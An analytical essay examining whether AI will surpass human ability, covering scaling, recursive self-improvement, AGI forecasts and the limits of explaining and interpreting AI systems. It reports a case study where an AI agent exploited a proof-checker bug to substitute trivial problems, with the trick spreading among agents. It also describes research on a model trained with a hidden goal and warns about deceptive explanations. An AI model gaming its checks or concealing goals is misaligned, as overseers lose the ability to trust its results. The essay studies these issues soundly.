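Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang with ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed in 2024. They would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system is general. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing a large program without bugs and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Most people can follow a film, but hardly anyone can make such a discovery, and no individual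 is likely to manage eight of the ten. A system could therefore fail this test and still be as capable as a typical person. The list is a better test of whether one system can match experts in many fields.

Most of these tests leave out physical ability, as do the definitions of Morris and of Hendrycks and their colleagues. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that anyone can neatly separate it from the rest of intelligence. In her 2021 essay "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", she counts the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the field's main mistakes, and cites research suggesting that human concepts depend on the body and its experience. A model that solves research problems in mathematics without a body is good evidence against a general version of the claim that concepts depend on the body. But Mitchell's doubt remains reasonable for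 knowledge that people get by handling things. In CogGym, for example, leading models failed to recognise a bicycle under a cloth that almost everyone could recognise.

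## The argument that AI will pass the human level, premise by premise

AI systems are ahead of people in some areas and behind them in others, so the claim that AI will surpass people in general is a prediction. The case for it has four premises:

1. The human level is not a natural ceiling.
2. The inputs to AI, chiefly compute, data and better algorithms, will keep growing.
3. More input yields more general ability.
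4. The gains will reach the abilities in which AI is now weak.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give the whole argument only a 41% chance. But the premises are connected: if AI systems begin to do much of the research that improves AI, for example, the last three all become more likely. The inputs also need to grow only until AI has passed people.

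### Why the human level is unlikely to be a ceiling

The human brain evolved under tight limits. It runs on about 20 watts, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and nerve cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. A data centre has none of these limits. Chess and Go programs also kept improving after they overtook the best players. The human level has no special place on Legg and Hutter's scale of universal intelligence, which continues up to the ideal agent AIXI. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if large groups of AI systems count.

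They list six advantages of digital systems, all of which increase with computing power:

| Advantage | Example | What more computing power adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | A model can read several books in seconds | More text, sound and sensor data per second |
| Processing speed | A model can work through a problem faster than a person | Faster steps, or more lines of reasoning at once |
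| Memory | A model can memorise large parts of the internet | More room for facts and for work in progress |
| Change of hardware | The same program can move to another computer | An immediate upgrade with each better machine |
| Exact copying | A copy has everything the original has learned | More copies at the same time |
| Shared experience | Copies can pool their records and use them for training | More copies to learn from |

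The advantages multiply one another. If a system works 50 times as fast as a person, it does a year's work in about a week, and 1,000 copies do about 1,000 years' work in that week. Faster computers help people too, but people still read, think and speak at the same speed.

These advantages also make AI less like people. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep models of the world and of one another because they can exchange information only slowly, and so must compress what they know into concepts that a listener can unpack. A machine that can send its entire memory to another machine may not need such concepts, or may form very different ones. More computing power could therefore make AI both more capable than people and less like them.

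Many fast copies won't necessarily think well together. Copies of one model share its blind spots and may all make the same mistake, so they lack the benefit that human groups get from members who know different things. Today's models also can't make full use of shared experience, because their parameters normally stay fixed after release. The first premise is still the safest of the four, since these are problems with particular systems and give no reason to expect a ceiling at the human level.

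### How long the inputs can keep growing

Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a third of the compute, a developer's effective compute triples even though the machines are the same. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies invest about 2.5 times as much in hardware, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the team rounds down to ten. At that rate, effective compute grows 100,000-fold in five years and 10-billion-fold in ten.

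Estimates of the algorithm factor vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures that include 2.5 for pretraining at the largest scale and 10 for all stages of development together. Effective compute grows 9.4-fold a year with the lower figure and 37.5-fold with the higher, which becomes a thousandfold difference over five years. The lower figure agrees with one long record, in which the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

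Investment can't keep growing at this rate for long. Suppose companies spend $300 billion on AI hardware in one year. If that grew 2.5-fold each year, they would be spending $29 trillion five years later, about a quarter of what the world now produces in a year. Only an enormous rise in income from AI could pay for that.

Electricity is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If the work chips do per unit of electricity grew 1.4-fold a year, demand for power would still grow about 2.4-fold. At that rate, demand of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, would reach 73 gigawatts in five years. Adding chips also brings diminishing returns, because moving data between memory and processors, or among thousands of chips, can take longer than the calculations.

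The three growth factors aren't independent either. Researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. A fall in investment could therefore slow that progress too.

Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stayed flat, the compute cost of a fixed task would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten. Today's most expensive AI abilities would become cheap and common. That could change the economy a great deal, but it wouldn't by itself take AI past the human level.

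Training data may also run short. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate more text, but a model that trains repeatedly on its own unselected output stops improving or gets worse. Generated text is more useful if the developer keeps only the good attempts out of many, which requires a way to recognise them.

The second premise therefore looks fairly safe for the next few years but doubtful over a decade or more. Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the 2020s, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for AI to surpass humans.

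### The imitation ceiling

How much extra compute helps depends on the method that uses it. If a program solves a puzzle of yes-or-no choices by trying every combination, each extra choice doubles the work. Ten times the compute then lets it handle only about three more choices, and 10 billion times the compute adds about 33. Chess programs became strong because they learned which moves to ignore. The third premise therefore depends on methods that turn compute into ability efficiently. Scaling laws can't settle whether the premise holds, because they predict a model's error rather than its abilities, but the record since 2020 mostly supports it.

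Critics also argue that a language model's ability should level off near that of the people who wrote its training text, because a perfect imitator of people would write no better than they do.

One reply is that the errors of many people can cancel out. Suppose 40% of players choose the best move in a chess position and the other 60% divide equally among six bad moves. A model that imitates them exactly plays the best move 40% of the time. A model that always picks the most popular move plays it every time. Developers can move between the two with a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probability p of each move and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

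new probability ∝ p^(1/T)

At T = 1 the model imitates the players exactly and chooses the best move with 40% probability. That probability rises to 73% at T = 0.5 and 98% at T = 0.25.

Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models only on games between fairly weak players. At low temperature, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of roughly 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players, apparently because their games were less varied. The method depends on people making different mistakes. On the trick problems of Hagendorff and colleagues, 55% of people gave the same wrong answer, so a model that always chose the most popular answer would do worse than the people it learned from.

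Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. An author can multiply two large primes and print the product followed by the primes. The author only had to multiply, but a model predicting the primes has to factor the product, which is far harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this point about language models in general in 2023. Perfect prediction would therefore require more than human ability, but training may not get models anywhere near perfect prediction.

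Reinforcement learning can take AI beyond human examples more directly, because it rewards success whether or not anyone has succeeded before. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and became better than any person at all three. Language models now learn mathematics partly through reinforcement learning. On 20 November 2026, according to the business site Inc. Russia, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof has more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. By 27 November, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks, and the proof passed all the main ones. Mathematicians still have to understand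 the result, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not yet recognised it.

If the proof holds up, Claude can't have copied it from its training text. But a mathematician took part, so the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

These replies don't answer Bouchard (2025), who argues in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, not a large stock of slowly acquired skills. He says that scaling up today's systems won't make them learn efficiently. Since he wrote, models have learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. This weakens his objection for learning within a session, but the objection remains strong for skills that last beyond it.

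### Abilities without a checkable answer

Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In other fields, the feedback is slow or disputed. Inc. Russia reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra on an 83-page paper about a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity. Physicists are still debating it, and no program can check whether nature works that way. In physics, chemistry and biology, someone eventually has to run an experiment, and AI can't speed up a chemical reaction or an organism's growth.

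Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe a related gap between "closed worlds" and "open worlds". Most benchmarks test closed worlds, where tasks are well specified, as in an exam question. People often show their intelligence in open worlds, where goals conflict, information is missing and nobody has agreed what a good result would be. For example, a nurse may have to calm a frightened patient while following hospital rules. Even a high score on closed-world tasks is weak evidence that an AI system can do such work.

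Some of AI's weak points are easier to check than others, though. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists the main problems that Demis Hassabis thinks researchers still have to solve, including continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning. Developers can test all three automatically, for instance by asking a system today about something it learned last week, so if these are hard engineering problems, a lack of feedback isn't the reason. Research judgement is harder to check because feedback on it is so slow. Physical skill lies in between, because a robot can often detect whether it dropped an egg, but each attempt takes time and equipment.

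AI already outperforms experts at persuasion, which has no correct answers in the way mathematics does. This is a reason for some optimism about the fourth premise. But developers can measure persuasion by counting donations or changed opinions, and many kinds of judgement have no such measurable outcome.

Feedback can be unreliable even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread through the group. More training with that checker would have made the agents better at cheating rather than at mathematics. The team calls this the evaluation problem. As AI surpasses people, developers need tests that are broad, fast and hard to fool, but people can no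 longer easily supply or check the right answers.

### When AI improves AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to improve AI, and the improved AI then helps more. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. AI can design better algorithms and chips, it can produce better training data, and groups of AI systems can specialise, which frees resources for further improvement.

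Cunningham and colleagues ask when this process would speed up by itself, with no growth in human labour or compute. A simplified version of their model needs one equation:

growth rate = g × A^(ε − 1)

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, starting at 1, and g is the growth rate at the start. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when A rises by 1%. Here is what happens if growth starts at 50% a year:

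| Elasticity ε | Growth rate when A = 4 | Growth rate when A = 16 | Years until A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 36 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 200% | 3.6 |

If ε is below 1, each improvement lowers the growth rate, and growth fades. If ε is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If ε is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate. In the last row, the formula gives an infinite A after four years, which Cunningham and colleagues call an intelligence explosion. A real system would reach some limit first.

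The elasticity has two parts:

ε = a + b × c

Here a measures how existing progress affects further progress without help from AI. The number b measures how much more progress researchers make when AI is 1% more capable, and c measures how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms are 1% more efficient. If a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, ε is 0.8 and growth fades. If AI becomes twice as helpful, so that b rises to 1, ε is 1.2 and growth accelerates. Good's intelligence explosion therefore doesn't follow from automation alone, since even a fully automated laboratory could have an elasticity below 1.

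The philosopher David Thorstad gave several reasons in 2024 to expect that kind of fading. One is that good ideas become harder to find, as they have in other fields. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the progress of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Another is that one slow step can hold up the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two necessary tasks that each make up half of the total cost. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, overall efficiency rises by only 82%. Even if that task became free, efficiency would only double.

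Thorstad adds that physical resources are limited and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. Chess ratings, for example, rose roughly in a straight line while computers became exponentially faster. He concludes that those who expect growth to keep accelerating over a long period are making an extraordinary claim and haven't given enough evidence for it.

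Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. A company could run 20 times as many within hours by taking computers from other work, while training people takes years. The reply is good for thinking and writing code but weaker for experiments, because more researchers would have to share the computers that experiments run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other training that didn't directly go into a released model.

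Thorstad's objections are strong against an endless intelligence explosion but weaker against the conclusion that AI will surpass humans, which might take only a short burst of faster progress. In chess, steady gains were enough for computers to beat the world champion.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. In their model, it does if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. At that rate, an eight-point rise doubles research productivity, whereas it would triple at 15% per point. They conclude that the effect isn't yet strong enough, but it has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration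 in the near future.

The 9% could easily be wrong, because people often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on workers' impressions.

The companies' own measures don't show how much AI is speeding up research. Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks have risen quickly, but they don't measure the pace of research as a whole. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, research would go at most five times as fast. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity expresses prediction error as e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's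 predicted loss of 1.974 is a perplexity of 7.2. Falling perplexity shows that pretraining is improving, but not whether people or AI caused the improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies for more useful figures on how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how spending is split among staff, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

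Some experts expect the loop to strengthen soon. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The comparison is plausible for tasks such as making code run faster, where a computer can measure the result. It is less convincing for choosing a new model design, which may need a large and expensive experiment to test.

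Even if AI does speed up its own development, its gains in ability could stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish abilities that improve algorithms from broader ones useful in the rest of the economy. If AI gets better mainly at optimising code, it can keep accelerating AI development without getting much better at managing a school or caring for patients. Recursive self-improvement would then make the second and third premises more likely but leave the fourth in doubt.

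### New concepts and other designs

Genewein and colleagues also discuss the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. The hypothesis is that today's models, which learn from ideas people have already put into words, may be very good at combining those ideas but unable to form basic new ones from raw observation. The team imagines a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge in that text. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

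This is an intuition about an experiment that nobody can run properly, since far too little text survives from that period. No single person could have made those advances either, which took centuries of work by many people, each using the concepts of earlier ones. The barrier is most serious if new concepts have to be tested against the physical world, because the speed of laboratory work, rather than of computers, would then limit progress. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AI systems might far surpass people even if no single system got past the barrier.

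LeCun goes further and denies that language models are the route to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate because a model produces its answer token by token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does. But the calculation assumes that a model can't recover from an error, and models that check their work often can.

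His other main argument concerns experience. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He also thinks an intelligent machine needs an internal model of the physical world to predict the results of its actions and to plan. But much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and people born blind become just as intelligent as others, so the amount of visual data can't be decisive. His argument is stronger for physical skills, where language models are weak.

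Genewein and colleagues partly agree with LeCun. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's standard methods won't be enough for human-level AGI, and name long-term learning and reliable decisions among the missing pieces. They leave open whether developers can add these to existing models or will need new designs. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, and proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a goal, so his objection is to one way of getting there.

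### Forecasts and what they count

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, makes separate forecasts for two kinds of AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as able to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically can. Full AGI could do everything the human mind can, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. He would accept that a system has reached the goal once it passes all the typical tasks and teams of people with full access to it search for months without finding a weak point.

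In September 2026, Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article. He also doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI. By the end of November he had raised his estimate to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, which links the change to the recent results in mathematics and physics. Inc. Russia calls the target simply "AGI", but his earlier 50% was for minimal AGI. Hardly anyone can prove a famous conjecture, so the new results are stronger evidence that AI can speed up research than that it can do the ordinary tasks in Legg's definition.

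Hassabis has also shortened his forecast. In January 2026 he defined AGI as a system with every human cognitive ability, including those of Einstein and Mozart, as well as the physical skills of athletes. He expected it in five to ten years. Around May he said 2030, give or take a year, and Tom's Guide reports that he now expects it in 2028 or 2029. It is unclear whether he still has such a demanding definition in mind. He has also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AI more seriously. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) accepts the January definition and expects no AGI this decade.

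Forecasts about AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could fully take over every *occupation*. The dates should be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the combined forecasts were 69 years apart.

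Forecasters have used other kinds of events too. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the programming that the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants predicted when Nick Bostrom would say that AGI had arrived.

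| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (2025) | A superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario |
| Legg (November 2026) | AI can do the cognitive tasks most people can (minimal AGI) | 65% by 2028 |
| Hassabis (2026) | AGI, definition uncertain | 2028 or 2029 |
| Marcus (2026) | AI has every human cognitive ability, and physical skill | Not this decade |
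| Bouchard (2025) | AI learns quickly and efficiently | Below 0.1% by the end of 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks (2023) | Machines outdo workers at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations (2023) | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction (2022) | Bostrom says AGI exists | About 20% by 2050 |

The forecasts from 2022 and 2023 use different definitions, and they are also outdated because they were made before most of the progress described here. The prediction site Metaculus keeps its questions open so forecasters can update their answers, but it also uses more than one definition. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a set of language and mathematics tests and learn an old video game. Its question about the first general AI also requires the system to assemble a complicated model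 car, so progress in robotics can change that forecast without changing the "weakly general" one.

Forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that science continues without major disruption. A forecast without that assumption must account for the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow AI down. Genewein and colleagues think accidents or a public backlash could cause such a slowdown, though competition between companies and countries makes it less likely. Forecasters can therefore agree about how fast the technology could advance and still give different dates for when it will surpass humans.

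## Whether more capable systems become harder to explain

An AI system can surpass people at a task without anyone knowing how it does so. Several words describe this situation, and they make claims of different strength:

- A system is *opaque* if people can't tell from its parts how it reaches its decisions. Anyone can download an open language model and look at every parameter, but billions of bare numbers tell a reader almost nothing.
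- A decision is *unexplained* if nobody has yet worked out how the system reached it.
- A decision is *unexplainable* if no account of it can be both completely accurate and understandable to people.
- An account is *incomprehensible* if it is accurate but no person can completely understand it.

Something that no one has explained yet may still be explainable. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Failures to explain today's models therefore can't prove that the models are unexplainable. That conclusion needs a separate argument that every future attempt will fail too.

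### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, offers such an argument. It is about superintelligent systems that face new situations, and he accepts that people can fully explain a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He repeated his two definitions in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The argument has three premises:

1. A complete account of how a large network made a decision is as complex as the network.
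2. People can understand only much simpler accounts.
3. A simpler account leaves something out, so it is not completely accurate.

In his example, a bank's neural network uses 100 facts about each person who applies for a mortgage. An explanation listing all 100 facts and every connection in the network would be useless to the applicant. But one naming only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the decision.

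The second premise is the safest, since people can keep only a few things in mind at once. The third doesn't hold for every decision, because a short explanation can be exact about a narrow question. Suppose the bank's system adds up points and approves anyone with a total above zero. An applicant's income and savings add 9 points, and the other 98 facts can subtract at most 6. "The bank approved you because of your income and savings" is short and accurate, since those two facts guarantee approval. If the other facts could subtract 12 points, the explanation would have to mention more of them. In a real network the facts interact instead of adding up, which makes such guarantees much harder to find.

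Yampolskiy supports the third premise with a theorem about compression. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. But like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result treats all possible cases alike, and a trained network is not a random string. Some possible networks have no shorter description, but the theorem doesn't show that developers end up with them.

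Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, he reasons, some decisions have no explanation. This argument is weak because a record of the steps a program took to reach an answer proves that it gave that answer, however long the record is. Gödel's theorem could matter only for a stronger claim, such as that the decision was the best one possible. Yampolskiy himself says that his mapping of decisions to statements need not preserve what a decision was about.

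Lastly, he expects that people could not understand any idea that requires an IQ of 250, because no one has ever tested that high. But an IQ score only ranks people against one another. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, a level expected in about one person in 10²³, and nobody knows how to assign such a number to an idea. People also understand things together that none of them could alone, by writing them down and dividing them among specialists.

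Read literally, the conclusion is still probably true of any large network, because "completely accurate" is a very high standard. Explanations of the weather and of people don't meet it either. Yampolskiy accepts this about people, citing experiments in which split-brain patients made up reasons for their own actions. Even a fairly small network fails this standard, so a large network's failure doesn't show that explanation gets harder with scale.

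### Explanations for a purpose

In science and medicine, an explanation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. Nobody can track the trillions of trillions of molecules in a car tyre, but temperature, pressure and volume explain why the tyre gets harder on a hot road. The gas law relating these quantities leaves out nearly everything about the molecules, yet engineers trust it because they know when it stops working.

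Partial explanations of AI systems can be useful too. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data all found the goal, without anything close to a complete explanation of the network. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would, and did not find it.

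Yampolskiy replies that understanding something is very different from almost understanding it. This is a strong reply when the goal is to rule out rare failures. If an explanation correctly predicts 99% of a system's decisions and the system makes a million decisions a day, it is wrong about 10,000 of them, and the dangerous decisions may be among those. Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced system could tailor a false explanation to its listener, so an explanation that satisfies people isn't necessarily a good one.

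Developers could instead build systems that make only explainable decisions. Yampolskiy objects that such systems would make worse decisions, but they aren't always much worse. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin described a list of three rules, using only age, sex and past offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial formula that American courts used. COMPAS was opaque because a company kept it secret, not because it was intelligent. For language, though, nobody has found a short list of rules that works nearly as well as a large model.

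### Chess tables and chess concepts

An endgame table records the result under perfect play of every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, more than 400 trillion in all. A program builds the table backwards, marking every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on. In one position, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate.

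Anyone can inspect all of this table, and a student can understand the program that makes it. Each move also has an accurate explanation, which is that every other move wins more slowly or doesn't win. But the full proof has far too many branches for anyone to read, and grandmasters can't say what many of the moves are for. The table isn't opaque or even intelligent, so the difficulty of understanding its moves comes from the game. More capable AI systems take on harder problems, so people may understand less of their work even if the systems become no more opaque.

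A study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, showed that people can learn some of the concepts a superhuman system uses. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept only concepts that were unusual in human games and that they could teach to another network through examples. After four leading grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these concepts and saw AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new puzzles.

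The study had only four players, so some of their improvement may have come from ordinary practice. The concepts also have no names, and a player who can use one still can't say exactly how AlphaZero chose its move. Still, the study is evidence that people can understand some knowledge beyond the human level. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that were teachable.

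### Proofs that nobody has understood

Mathematics now provides the largest test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version that a computer could check. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

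Lean is itself a program and has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that its checking depends on a small piece of code called the kernel. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. When all the versions accept a proof, it is very unlikely to contain an error.

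Such a check certifies the theorem, but it may not certify the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI can change the argument when it translates a written proof into Lean, and Lean will accept the result as long as it proves the theorem. They found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who studies the written proof to learn why the checked one works may therefore be studying a different argument.

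DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mass-produced proofs separate solving a problem from understanding it. They say a theorem becomes knowledge only once mathematicians have read, criticised and used it, and that there isn't enough human attention to do this for hundreds of dense manuscripts. Their point about attention is convincing, but they go too far in calling the results dead. The Russian news site Mosregtoday, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that one of the October results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, has already simplified the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim, although he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof.

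Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says people might not understand a proof either because its author explained it badly or because it is too complicated to read in a lifetime. His comments appear in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese report on a series of interviews.

Nobody yet knows which of these applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Nobody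 has had time to simplify the code, so it may contain a much shorter proof.

People faced the same problem long before modern AI. In 1976, mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. Mathematicians accept the theorem, although the mathematician Terence Tao says in the same interviews that nobody has found a conceptually clear proof since.

Whether a formal check can replace an explanation depends on what someone needs. Hundreds of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and for their authors a reliable check of a proof would be enough. It would be of little help to someone who wants to use the ideas in the proof. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority, though he believes such results. A formal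 check also requires an exact statement of what counts as correct. Mathematicians can write such statements, but nobody can write one for "the right treatment for this patient", so people still need an explanation for most decisions.

### Readable features

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network by studying its internal workings. Examining one unit at a time isn't enough, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A network seems to store more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

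A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts again. It rewrites the activity of one layer, a list of numbers, as a sum of a few features:

activity ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, one for each feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at the moment. The constant pattern b is always present. Training reduces the squared difference between the real activity and the rebuilt activity, plus a penalty:

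λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The penalty, weighted by the number λ, pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is strong and try to name the feature.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find up to 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in nearly every conversation, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model does.

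The features still leave a lot out. Those found by Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity, so up to 35% was missing. The missing part affects how well a model performs. When OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's real activity with a version rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

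Several results from 2025 raise doubts about the features that sparse autoencoders find. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same model but with different random starting values, and in one case only 30% of the features matched. Thomas Heap and colleagues found that features from networks with random connections could look about as interpretable as those from trained networks. An interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the concept, unless changing the feature also changes the network's behaviour. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that a simpler method detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders, and the team shifted much of its effort away from them.

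Researchers have also traced how features affect one another as a model produces an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Are larger networks harder to read?

In the most direct comparison of networks, in 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed people pictures that strongly activated one unit of a vision network and others that hardly activated it. The participants then said which of two new pictures would activate the unit more. If they could tell, they had some idea of what the unit did. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers on 767 units from nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand, and none of the networks did better than GoogLeNet, a network from 2014.

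The next year, Zimmermann and other colleagues replaced the human judges with an automatic measure that agreed well with their judgments, and applied it to 835 vision networks. Networks that classified pictures more accurately tended to have less readable units. This is the clearest evidence for a trade-off between ability and readability. However, it covers only single units in vision networks, and units could become harder to read while the network's features stayed just as clear.

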